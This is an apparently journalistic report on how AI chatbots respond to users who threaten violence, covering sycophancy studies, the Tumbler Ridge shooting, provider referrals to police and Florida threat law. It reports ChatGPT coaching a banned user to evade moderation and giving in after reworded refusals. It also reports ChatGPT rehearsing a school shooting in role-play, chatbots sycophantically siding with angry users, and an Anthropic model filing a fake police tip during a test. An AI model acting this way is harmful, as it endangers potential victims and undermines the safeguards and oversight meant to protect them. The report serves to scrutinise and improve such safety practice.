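Providers have a commercial reason to let their assistants side with users. Participants rated the agreeable replies about 9% better and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. Companies train assistants partly on users' ratings, so unless they correct for this, the training would favour replies like "he has it coming". Users' preference for agreement also makes de-escalation harder, because an assistant that challenges Derek's colleague too early may drive him to a more agreeable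 one, and can then do nothing for Derek.

Cheng and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2025. The 11 models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and all three companies have since released newer generations. The 51% and 47% figures are therefore out of date, and current assistants may do better or worse. The finding about participants should stay valid for longer, because it depends on how people react to being told they are right.

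### Refusing to help and talking someone out of it

Some tests go beyond quarrels to users who say they want to kill. In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN collected 720 responses from ten popular chatbots. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the testers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues. They hinted at a motive, such as by making racist remarks, and asked for practical help.

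The study distinguished refusing, when a chatbot won't supply the map or the advice on weapons, from discouraging, when it tries to persuade the user not to attack anyone. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that only Claude and My AI refused more than half the time. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Claude was also the only chatbot that regularly discouraged the user. It did so in 76% of its responses and often added the details of a crisis line.

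Chatbots that refuse to help with an attack don't always argue against it. My AI mostly refused but did not reliably try to change the user's mind. It also lowered anger in the Singapore experiment, so a chatbot can be good at soothing people and withholding information but poor at arguing against violence. Claude argued against the attack more often than it refused. DIGIT gives its refusal rate as 68%, so at least 8% of its responses must have argued against the attack without refusing. Some of those responses may have contained something useful to an attacker.

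For Derek's colleague, discouragement matters more. A school shooter may need advice on weapons, but a man who plans to punch someone he sees every day needs very little from an assistant. If it refuses to find Derek's address, he can still wait in the car park. A bare refusal may also end the conversation before the assistant has asked him about Monday.

With about 72 responses for each chatbot, Claude's 76% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and more if responses within a scenario resembled one another. The gap between Claude and Perplexity is far too big to be due to chance, but smaller differences could be. Gizmodo called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour, but alarming. Companies have updated the models behind these chatbots since 2025, so the ranking may have changed. The testers were only pretending, so the study could measure whether a chatbot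 tried to discourage an attack but not whether the attempt would have worked.

OpenAI's May 2026 evaluation also scored replies in conversations that imitated high-risk situations. The gains in harm-to-others cases were 16% within long conversations and 52% across separate ones, compared with 50% and 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the 16%, if it is a relative increase, could mean a rise from 50% to 58%, which leaves many failures, or from 80% to about 93%. Without those rates, it is also impossible to tell from these figures whether ChatGPT handles threats to others better or worse than it handles suicide.

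OpenAI also checked its safety summaries, the notes on earlier warning signs, in more than 4,000 evaluations. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary can affect a user's later chats. If Derek's colleague wrote that he wanted to hit Derek and the summary recorded that he had hit him, ChatGPT would treat an innocent question about the office car park as much more sinister. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries, so the extra caution doesn't seem to spoil everyday use.

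The result across separate conversations came from GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model in May. OpenAI has since released newer models and would have to repeat the test on them to show that the improvement has lasted.

OpenAI's tests and the CCDH study rate a reply as safe or unsafe by its content. They don't measure whether an angry man would answer it or close the chat. "I can't help with that. If you are in danger, call the emergency services" would probably be rated safe, but it gives Derek's colleague no reason to keep writing.

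### Whether anyone was less violent afterwards

None of these experiments measured whether a participant later committed violence. The nearest evidence comes from Kjærvik and Bushman's review, in which calming activities reduced aggression by 0.74 standard deviations. But researchers usually measured aggression with questionnaires, or with a game in which participants punish an imaginary opponent with blasts of noise. Someone who chooses quieter blasts after a breathing exercise is not necessarily less likely to attack a colleague. The chatbot trials with human participants measured only the feelings and intentions that people reported right after the chat.

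Violence is difficult to study because it is rare, even among people who threaten it. Suppose, for illustration, that one furious user in 1,000 assaults somebody within a month, and that a better way of talking to them would halve that number. A trial would need about 47,000 users in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A university would find it hard to recruit that many furious people, but a provider with hundreds of millions of users could find them. The provider would also have to learn which users had committed an assault, which would mean matching chats to police records. De-escalation depends on users' trust, and this matching would worry many of them.

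A provider could fairly compare two styles of reply that both seem reasonable, such as asking about Monday straight away or first asking about the written warning, but it could not fairly leave one group's threats unanswered. A less ambitious trial could measure how many users kept talking, how many disclosed a plan or dropped one, and whether they still felt the same two days later. Derek's colleague may be calm at ten on Friday night because the chatbot was sympathetic, or because he is tired. His answer on Sunday evening would be better evidence, although he might not answer honestly if he had decided to carry out his threat.

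## The Tumbler Ridge shooter: banned, but neither helped nor reported

None of the experiments followed a user who went on to kill. OpenAI's staff read the chats of one such user eight months before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. They banned her account but did not tell the police. She opened another account, and ChatGPT kept talking to her about guns and killing until the day of the attack.

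### From the ban to the attack

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a troubled teenager who had been describing gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to alert the police. Company leaders decided the case didn't meet OpenAI's threshold for doing so, a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, according to Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026). The company banned the account and took no further action.

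Accounts differ on how many OpenAI employees wanted to report the account. Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter survived gunshot wounds to the head and neck, puts the number at 12 in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026), the plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account found a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. These accounts could both be true. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs are asking for all of OpenAI's internal documents on the decision. Those documents might show how many employees wanted a report.

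Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) describes how the shooter logged on with a second account soon after the ban and discussed firearms, explosives and becoming a notorious killer. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public.

On 10 February 2026 she asked ChatGPT about the timing of earlier school shootings. She then shot her mother and her 11-year-old brother dead at home, drove to the secondary school, and killed five pupils and an educational assistant before killing herself. The Wall Street Journal revealed the ban 11 days later. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient".

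### How ChatGPT replied

Most of what the public knows about ChatGPT's replies comes from Mother Jones, an American magazine whose reporter reviewed parts of the chat history and spoke to anonymous sources who knew about it. Global News' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* cautions that the magazine's September article does not describe its sources. That is slightly unfair, because the article explains why they are anonymous, but outsiders still can't check the excerpts against the full chat history. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions.

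Soon after the ban, Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT about it. She said she had named a real shopping mall as the target and herself as the attacker, but claimed the scenario wasn't real. This was a good opportunity for ChatGPT to ask what she had been thinking of doing, whether she had a gun, or whether anyone at home knew how she felt. Instead, it explained why a moderation system would flag such content and advised her on how to avoid getting caught again, writing, "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it."

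ChatGPT did refuse some requests. In August it declined to write a scenario in which she attacked a college campus, then wrote it when she changed the wording. In December it refused to help with a gun accessory, citing safety, then helped when she asked again. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that when she sent a photo of a gun part she had made, with her name on it, ChatGPT called it "super cute". ChatGPT also affirmed that she was immoral, sadistic and fixated on death.

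Those affirmations were an especially harmful kind of endorsement, because she had a history of psychiatric hospitalisations and ChatGPT was agreeing that cruelty was part of her character. To validate her instead, ChatGPT could have said something like "It sounds as if you think about death a lot" and asked how long that had been going on. The refusals did little good either, since they gave her nothing to respond to except the wording of her request.

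Unlike the man who is furious with Derek, Van Rootselaar shows little open anger in the published excerpts, and she sent a smiley face with her photo. An assistant that tried to calm only users who sounded enraged would have missed her.

The excerpts are also a tiny part of the chat history, which the provincial government and the school district count at more than 29,000 messages on over 4,000 pages. OpenAI refers to more than 10,000 messages, perhaps because it left out ChatGPT's replies. A journalist looking for ChatGPT's role in an attack will naturally pick out the worst replies. It isn't publicly known how often ChatGPT refused, whether it ever asked her if she meant what she wrote, or how often it suggested a helpline. The families allege that it neither challenged her nor guided her towards real-world help, according to Ta Nea's *Οικογένειες θυμάτων μηνύουν την OpenAI για χρήση του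 ChatGPT από τον δράστη* (2026).

On 3 December a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chats sealed, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed narrow redactions, mainly of practical advice on making weapons. She also wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' complaints are due to be made public, almost unredacted, on 8 December. Plaintiffs quote whatever helps their case, so even these complaints may not show how typical the worst replies were.

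According to the lawsuits, the model was GPT-4o. OpenAI has since released several newer models, so the replies are poor evidence of how ChatGPT would treat the same user now. But in April 2026, two months after the attack, the Mother Jones reporter pretended to plan a mass shooting and could still get around ChatGPT's occasional refusals.

### Credible, but eight months away

In an open letter after the attack, OpenAI said it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" when it banned the first account.

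The company's leaders were right that an attack was not imminent. It was eight months off, and Van Rootselaar had been writing about a mall, not a school. OpenAI now argues in court that none of her messages mentioned the school, and that her use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three from November 2025. But the Secret Service study found that people who attack public figures have often developed the idea over months or years. A reviewer who waits until such an attack is imminent gives up the months in which the police, a doctor or a relative could do the most. A user who writes less is also not necessarily less dangerous, since she may have made up her mind or be talking to somebody else.

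A strict imminence test can work only if the provider keeps monitoring the user, so that it can report them when the danger becomes more immediate. OpenAI's ban removed the account the company was monitoring. In later chats, the shooter combined an interest in mass shootings with work on real guns. Those chats would have made a much stronger case for a report, but OpenAI did not connect them with the user it had banned.

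OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so reviewers no longer need a stated target, means and time. The company says it would refer Van Rootselaar's account to the police if it came up today, which suggests a larger change than the text of the policy does. She had already named a target in June 2025, and nothing in the published account of those chats points to an attack within days. If OpenAI would now report her anyway, its reviewers are presumably interpreting "imminent" more broadly than before. The company has not said how soon an attack must be to count as imminent.

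### From a few dozen reports a year to 200 in a quarter

Before the attack, OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Mint. In the summer of 2025, staff from several departments met to work out the criteria for referrals, using about ten cases. Investigators wanted to report far more often. The legal team argued for giving users more privacy, a view Altman had reportedly expressed inside the company.

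OpenAI made a little over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would make over 800 in a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier number. The comparison is rough because the earlier number comes from unnamed insiders and the newer one from the company, and they may not count the same things. Still, different counting methods are unlikely to explain a difference that large.

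It is much harder to say whether the additional reports did any good. OpenAI says they help disrupt violent plots, and links to news stories about two suspects. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists what OpenAI hasn't disclosed: the countries and agencies involved, how many cases concerned a threat to a specific person, how many led to arrests or charges, and how many users or conversations the referrals came from. OpenAI also hasn't said which measures its promised safety report will contain.

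To decide whether to talk to users before reporting them, it would help to know how many of the 200 users turned out to be joking or venting, and how many ChatGPT had asked about their intentions before staff called the police. If ChatGPT had asked very few, a rise in reports may be partly due to doubts that a question could have cleared up.

OpenAI publishes counts of government requests for information about its users. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 620 requests for data other than the content of chats, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. These counts don't show how often the company goes to the police on its own initiative.

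### Hours of conversation with a Texas teenager

One of the users OpenAI's staff argued about was a teenager in Texas. After school, he would reportedly ask ChatGPT to role-play a shooting in which he killed his teachers and classmates. He uploaded pictures of himself holding a gun, a map of the school, and photos of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing, along with their boyfriends. ChatGPT reportedly played along for hours at a time. It advised him where to enter the building, described the victims he would meet, and suggested what to say when the police arrived.

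OpenAI's leaders decided not to report the user in the Texas case. The employees who described the case to the Journal knew of no later violence by him. The company did contact the police about a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting.

The Texas chats show that a long conversation has no value by itself. Hostage negotiators prolong a conversation so that they can persuade someone to give up the gun, but ChatGPT spent the hours rehearsing the attack with the user. On this account, ending the conversation would have been better, and OpenAI now lets ChatGPT do so when a user seems fixated on violence. Dropping the fiction and asking whose gun it was would have been better still.

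This user apparently hasn't attacked anybody, but that doesn't show that the fantasy was harmless or gave him an outlet, because he would probably have done nothing whatever ChatGPT wrote. Research on venting anger gives no reason to expect role-play to help, although none of the studies tested anything quite like it. Threat assessors look for details like a weapon and a map of a real school, so his case deserved at least a question from ChatGPT and a second look from a reviewer before anyone classified it as fiction.

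### Would a report have prevented the attack?

British Columbia says in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The RCMP, Canada's federal police force, is investigating the attack. John Rice, the families' Canadian lawyer, also calls the killings specific, predictable and preventable.

The police had visited the household repeatedly and had once removed guns, which supports the province's claim up to a point. OpenAI didn't have this history, but it had a description of a mass shooting with the user herself as the attacker. If officers had heard about the chats, they could have considered them alongside the history and asked again what weapons were in the house.

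However, another police visit might not have prevented the attack, since several earlier visits and the removal of guns had not. In June 2025 officers would have been asking a teenager about a scenario she said was invented, and she might have persuaded them, as Poddar persuaded the campus police. Much of the preparation also came after June, and the published chats about gun parts date from September onwards. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a person in Washington State who allegedly gave Van Rootselaar money and advice during the six months before the shooting and talked with her online every day. The accused has pleaded not guilty, but if the charge is true, Van Rootselaar had a human accomplice whom OpenAI's reviewers could not see.

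A report would probably have improved the odds of preventing the shooting, but nobody can say by how much, and the evidence supports only "could have prevented". The failure of earlier police visits is a reason to expect less from a report, but it doesn't make not reporting a better choice, especially since she got round the ban almost immediately. A report on the second account, in the autumn or winter, would have had a better chance than one in June.

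OpenAI explained its decision not to report by arguing that reporting too readily could also cause harm, particularly by distressing a young person and their family when police turn up unannounced. The experience of crisis lines shows that this worry is legitimate, and it must weigh heavily when a company is considering many users who will never hurt anyone. It was a weaker reason in this case because police had been to the shooter's home before, although OpenAI presumably didn't know that.

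OpenAI also had options besides prompting a police visit or doing nothing. Constantin reports that since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, if their accounts are linked to the teenager's. A parent can ask questions without involving the police and can lock up a gun. But Van Rootselaar shot her mother first, so alerting a parent may put someone in danger as well as bring help.

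### The lawsuits

As of early December 2026, OpenAI and Altman face 41 lawsuits over the attack in federal court in California. Relatives of victims filed seven in April, and witnesses announced 30 more in September. The province and the local school district followed on 21 September. In the Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), David Eby, then the premier, blamed OpenAI for the September suits, saying it had left mediation.

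The plaintiffs allege negligence, a defective product, and aiding and abetting a mass shooting. The province also wants OpenAI to pay for a new secondary school. OpenAI denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on whether they are true.

The place of trial matters a great deal to the families. Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about 470,000 Canadian dollars, and their lawyers say that relatives of a child killed in British Columbia can often recover nothing. OpenAI asked in September to move the case to British Columbia, and Corley is due to hear the request on 17 December.

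In November OpenAI also asked her to dismiss all the suits. It argues that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects conversations with a chatbot, and that ChatGPT can't be a defective product because it is an online service. The husband of one victim had invoked the therapist's duty to protect. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. That is plainly true, but the plaintiffs can still argue that a company has a special relationship with a user, as in Tarasoff, when its staff have read the user's violent chats and its product keeps responding to that user.

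British Columbia has changed government since it sued. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) reports that the departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, called on the incoming premier, Lorne Doerkson, to confirm that the province would continue the lawsuit. The province was still a plaintiff when Corley ruled on the chats in December, and was opposing OpenAI's attempt to keep them secret.

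## Users reported to the police in 2026: a joke, a diary and a plan

After the Tumbler Ridge attack, providers reported several users who had written about killing people. None of those users is known to have attacked anyone afterwards. The police may have stopped some of them, and others may never have intended an attack. The table compares the three cases that are detailed enough, drawing mainly on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* and IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'*.

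| | San Francisco man | Florida woman | Darren Zhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Claude | Claude | ChatGPT |
| Words | Had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights" | Would "shoot up" a sheriff's office | "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month" |
| Target | Dario Amodei, the chief executive | Lee County Sheriff's Office | His former girlfriend, later her family too |
| Weapon mentioned | An AR-15 rifle he said he had bought | A new gun, in a message the next night | Several guns |
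| Time from message to report | Four days | Not published, but deputies had arrested her within four days | Up to about two months |
| User's explanation | He was joking | She used Claude as a diary | His lawyer described a mental health episode |
| Outcome | No arrest or charge | Felony charge | Guilty plea, eight years' probation |
| Assistant's replies | Not published | Not published | Not published |

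### The rifle and the chief executive

The San Francisco man wrote to Claude on the afternoon of Friday 14 August. Anthropic banned his account and reported him to the city's police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. According to Common Dreams, the company said that he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic" but gave officers no transcripts. Boguslaw reports in The American Prospect that the company cited an internal policy, and criticises Anthropic for reporting a user's words and then withholding them.

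The criticism is fair, because the police had to judge how dangerous he was from a summary by the company he had threatened. In the Tarasoff case, the campus police at least had a psychologist's diagnosis.

Anthropic had reason to be nervous. In April a man had slipped into its lobby behind an employee and told a guard that an executive was going to be killed, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*. The company also tracks people it finds worrying over time, but no report says whether the San Francisco man was one of them.

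Claude could have asked him on the Friday whether he really had the rifle and what he meant to do with it. If he had said he was messing about, reviewers would have had his explanation all weekend. That wouldn't have proved he was harmless, because someone who had bought a rifle to shoot somebody might say the same. But a user who goes on to complain about a bad answer and drops the subject is less worrying than one who knows when Amodei leaves the office. A question could have changed this decision, but whether it should have depends on the rest of the conversation, which outsiders haven't seen.

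### When the provider is the target

Anger at an assistant can put people in danger, because a furious user may threaten the company behind it. In the newest case, a South Korean man in his forties told Claude on 24 November that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and ship the explosives as cargo. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic contacted the FBI immediately and that Korean police then traced him through his IP address.

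Police searched a man's flat near Seoul on 2 December over a threat he had written to Claude, according to The Straits Times' *Police raid South Korean man’s home over threat to Claude AI chatbot*. A tactical unit was on standby, but officers found no explosives. The man said he had been swearing at Claude as a joke because he disliked its answers, and officers judged that he posed no danger. Police were still considering whether they could charge him over words he had written only to a chatbot.

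Eight days passed between the threat and the search, and Claude could have taken a few seconds to ask what had gone wrong with its answers. Nobody has published its replies, so it may have asked. A question could well have shown that the man was angry about a bad answer and had no means of sending a bomb to California. Anthropic might reasonably have called the FBI anyway, since a parcel bomb could kill people uninvolved in the quarrel, but it could have described the threat more accurately.

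In June Anthropic's security staff reported an Oklahoma man to the police. He wanted a refund and a person to talk to, and he wrote that since the company wouldn't provide one, he would come to its office with his pistol. The Wall Street Journal doesn't state whether he sent this to Claude or in some other way. A call from an employee about his refund might have calmed him, and the police could have looked into the pistol at the same time.

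A provider has a conflict of interest in these cases. Its reviewers may work in the building the user has threatened, and they may overestimate the danger because they are frightened. They also know better than anyone who has been coming to the building. Having someone outside the company read the chat as well would be a sensible precaution, provided this did not delay an urgent report.

### The diary

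The Florida woman wrote to Claude at 5:10 a.m. on Saturday 26 September. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Kresak, 2026) gives the fullest wording: she would shoot up the sheriff's office "right the [bleep] now". A little after one o'clock the next night, she wrote that she had got a new gun. An automated system flagged the messages, and a human review team reported them. Deputies arrested her at home without incident.

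She told them that she used Claude as a diary. According to RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*, she also denied really intending to attack. The court scheduled her arraignment, where she would answer the charge, for 2 November. Press accounts from the start of December give no outcome, so the charge remains an allegation.

Her explanation is plausible but shouldn't reassure a reviewer much, because some of the people in the Secret Service study had also hinted at an attack in their diaries.

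Asking her questions would have been most useful right after her Saturday message. She had written "right now", so if she meant it, Claude needed to learn immediately where she was and whether she had a gun. An answer such as "in bed, they towed my car" would have made the threat much less alarming. But about 20 hours later she was still writing and had named a weapon as well as a target, so by then only a very convincing answer should have prevented a report.

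Chats with Anthropic's AI also led to an arrest in San Antonio, Texas. The FBI alerted local police to messages dated 11 August about shooting children at a nearby elementary school. Police arrested a 22-year-old man on a felony charge of making a terroristic threat. WBAP's *Man Arrested After AI Chats Detail Alleged Plan To ‘Shoot Up Kids’* (2026) reports that his bail is $250,000.

### The plan

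Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old analyst at Goldman Sachs in Florida, began writing to ChatGPT in March 2026 about the end of a six-month relationship. According to Gazeta News' *Homem da Flórida é denunciado ao FBI após relatar ao ChatGPT planos* (2026), he first wrote about wanting his ex-girlfriend back and his jealousy of other men. Over the next two months he described kidnapping, raping and killing her. He named the places she went and where her classes were. In one plan he would wait outside her gym with flowers and shoot her if she turned him down.

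He also kept contacting her through new numbers and accounts after she blocked him. She was afraid of how he would react and at first told nobody in authority, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans*. The FBI passed OpenAI's records to the local sheriff in May. Deputies went to check on her, and she gave them screenshots of his threats. They arrested him on 29 May.

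No assistant could have reached a frightened woman who had not asked for help, as those deputies did. What she showed them confirmed that the chats were more than fantasy.

Zhou pleaded guilty on 13 August to aggravated stalking, making written threats and misusing a communications device. The judge accepted the plea deal after the woman agreed to its terms. He gave Zhou eight years' probation, with an electronic monitor for the first two, and ordered him to stay away from the woman and from guns. He also withheld adjudication, a Florida procedure that spared Zhou a formal conviction.

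A clarifying question should not have changed the decision to report Zhou, but it might have led to an earlier report. IBTimes UK dates his threat to kill her "by the end of this month" to March, while Infobae's *Un hombre de Florida confesó a ChatGPT que quería matar* (2026) cites a news agency that dates OpenAI's formal report to May. If both dates are right, his deadline had passed weeks before OpenAI told anyone, and she was lucky that he did not act on it. ChatGPT could have asked in March whether he had been near her and what he had ready, and his answers might have persuaded a reviewer to act in time.

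His answers might also have been false. He told ChatGPT that he had bought an AR-15, a Glock pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer said he owned no firearms. Users can therefore invent a weapon as well as hide one. Police can check whether a user has a weapon, but no published account shows whether the San Francisco man or the Florida woman had the gun they mentioned.

### Half a conversation

The deputy who read Zhou's chats found a pattern of "rehearsal and planning". The records contained everything Zhou had written but none of ChatGPT's replies. The missing replies probably made little difference in Zhou's case, because he had also threatened the woman directly.

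In other cases, leaving out the assistant's messages could badly mislead the police. In the invented exchange about Leah, the man mentioned Friday and the petrol only after the assistant asked what he was thinking of doing. Without that question, he would appear to have announced his plan unprompted. Similarly, if ChatGPT's suggestions were removed from the Texas teenager's role-play, he would seem to have worked out more of the attack himself than he did.

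A provider that reports a user should therefore send the assistant's replies as well. The replies reveal little more about the user than his own messages do, and they show the police whether he was answering a question, continuing a story or raising the subject himself, and whether the assistant tried to calm him. The public evidence does not show whether Claude or ChatGPT tried to calm the user in any of the three cases.

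### How Florida law treats a private threat

The Florida woman and Zhou both faced charges under Florida Statute 836.10. The statute forbids sending, posting or transmitting a written or electronic threat to kill or injure someone, or to carry out a mass shooting or an act of terrorism, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*. The offence is a second-degree felony, punishable by up to 15 years in prison.

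The threat must also be sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". Someone who writes a threat in a notebook and keeps it in a drawer hasn't sent it to anyone, but typing the same words to Claude transmits them to Anthropic, whose staff may read a flagged chat. Tom's Hardware points out that this may be enough to bring the conversation under the law. Prosecutors could then argue that human review, which exists to prevent violence, makes the message a crime.

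Derek's colleague would risk prosecution if he lived in Florida. "I'm going to smash his face in" is a written threat to injure a named person, and the statute does not require Derek to have seen it.

No court appears to have settled whether a chat with an assistant counts. Zhou's guilty plea didn't test the point, because he had also threatened his former girlfriend directly. In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the state can punish someone for a threat only if he was at least reckless about whether others would take his words as threatening violence. A user who sincerely believed that no human would read the chat could also argue that he wasn't reckless. That argument is much weaker if the assistant had just told him that staff might read it.

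Floridians have been arrested under this kind of law despite saying they were joking. In 2025 a 15-year-old sent a Snapchat and a group message saying everyone at her school was getting shot. She told detectives she was joking because she was angry at not being allowed to leave early, but they arrested her anyway, according to the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's *East Lake High School Student Arrested for Written Threats* (2025). In Lee County itself, WINK News (2022) reported on a boy facing a felony charge over what he described as a joke text to a friend. Both had at least sent their messages to other people.

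A report in Florida can therefore lead to much more than a conversation with officers at the door. The San Francisco man faced no charge after mentioning a rifle and a named target, while the Florida woman could go to prison for something she says was a diary entry. Anthropic cannot control what a prosecutor does with its report, but it can foresee it, and reporting someone who was only venting can do more harm where the law is this broad. That strengthens the case for asking the user a question before reporting a threat that is vague or far off.

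### False alarms at school

Schools have used software to scan private writing for threats for longer than AI companies have. In 2025 the Associated Press investigated the results. One case involved a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican. In an online chat, she made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. The school's software flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother said she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. Tennessee law requires schools to report threats of mass violence to the police immediately, which leaves little chance to ask a pupil what she meant.

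The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, received more than 1,200 alerts from its software in ten months. Staff decided that almost two-thirds were not a real problem, and over 200 had come from homework. These figures cover alerts about self-harm and other worries as well as violence, so they don't give a false-alarm rate for threats. Because people who knew the pupils checked the alerts before anyone outside the school heard of them, several hundred false alarms took up some staff time but did not lead to those pupils being jailed.

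Providers also have people review alerts before anyone contacts the police, but these reviewers have never met the user and work from text alone. A reviewer can't ask a girl about her joke, as a teacher could, and has to rely on what the assistant asked her.

An assistant can also raise a false alarm by itself if a developer gives it a way to contact people. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc'd To The FBI* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models filed a fake homicide tip with the Philadelphia police during an automated test in July. Anthropic told the police about it 81 days later. Such false alarms are a good reason to let people decide whether to report a user.

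### Somebody else's account

Some false alarms are deliberate. Swatting means tricking the police into raiding someone's home by reporting an invented emergency there. In 2025, OpenAI announced that it might refer users to the police. Al-Sibai asked in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* how the company would stop swatters from posing as someone else and typing violent threats.

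The trick would not take much skill. Derek, still annoyed about the written warning, could find his colleague's laptop unlocked at lunchtime and type a plan to shoot the manager into the colleague's ChatGPT account. The account, the device and the internet connection would all belong to the colleague. The Korean police found the man through an IP address, which can lead officers to a home or an office but does not show who was typing.

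Police have arrested people over messages that they deny writing, though none of the 2026 cases is known to have involved this. In 2021 deputies in Lee County held a 12-year-old boy with autism overnight because an email from his school account threatened to shoot students. His family and lawyer say that he did not send it and that the school principal rang them to apologise (Levy, *‘Shoddy’ police work led to arrest of autistic child over threat*, 2021). In neighbouring Collier County, a woman is suing the sheriff over an arrest that she blames on a fake text message (Cedar News, *Naples woman sues Collier sheriff*, 2026).

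An assistant's questions don't protect the account's owner here, and may make matters worse, because they would go to the impostor, who could confirm the target, the weapon and the day. Reviewers would then see a user who, when asked directly, had described a plan. Reviewers could compare the messages with how the owner usually writes and look for a login from a new device, but Derek would pass the device check because he was using his colleague's own laptop.

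The provider could also contact the account's owner by phone or email and ask whether he wrote the messages. That would clear up a lunchtime prank in minutes. It would also warn a real attacker, so it suits threats that are vague or not imminent. If the danger seems immediate, the provider has to call the police. It should tell them that it knows which account sent the messages but not who typed them.

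### Telling the user before asking

American police must warn a suspect in custody before they question him, but no such rule applies to an AI assistant. A user who tells an assistant which gun he owns may be giving evidence against himself, much as a suspect might under questioning, and he is likely to be less careful because the assistant sounds sympathetic.

Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September, lets it share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to "any person or to property". The harm does not have to be imminent. On that wording, Anthropic could report Derek's colleague on the Friday evening, even if he had threatened only Derek's car.

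A separate, stricter policy covers government requests for user data. Anthropic generally wants a warrant or other legal process, but makes an exception for emergencies that may lead to imminent physical harm or death. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'* explains that the company normally tells users when a government asks for their data, though not always in emergencies. In the San Francisco, Florida and Korean cases, Anthropic went to the authorities on its own initiative. Its published count of government requests excludes reports of this kind, so the count for the second half of 2025, which lists no emergency requests, can't be used to tell how often Anthropic made such reports.

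Researchers have begun to compare what providers disclose. In *AI Accomplices?*, published on 23 November by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno examined what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta tell the public about violent content, starting with their websites. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* describes their work as a search for the steps between a flagged message and a call to the police. It criticises Anthropic's policies for setting out what the company may do, but not who decides or what happens to flagged conversations that are not reported. A user who read them all would still not know what would get him reported. OpenAI, which *AI Accomplices?* did not cover, has published more about its steps and criteria.

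Few users read these policies, so they may satisfy a lawyer without informing an angry person at five in the morning. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, concludes that the Florida woman apparently didn't know that employees could read her chats. After her arrest, the sheriff told users that they are "never truly anonymous", which would have been more useful for her to hear beforehand.

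When an assistant starts asking about targets and weapons, it should say who may read the answers. It could write to Derek's colleague, "Before you answer, you should know that staff at the company may read this chat, and they can contact the police if they think someone will get hurt. Do you mean it about Monday?" The assistant should not say that staff will read the chat, because it may not know, and it must never say that the conversation is private.

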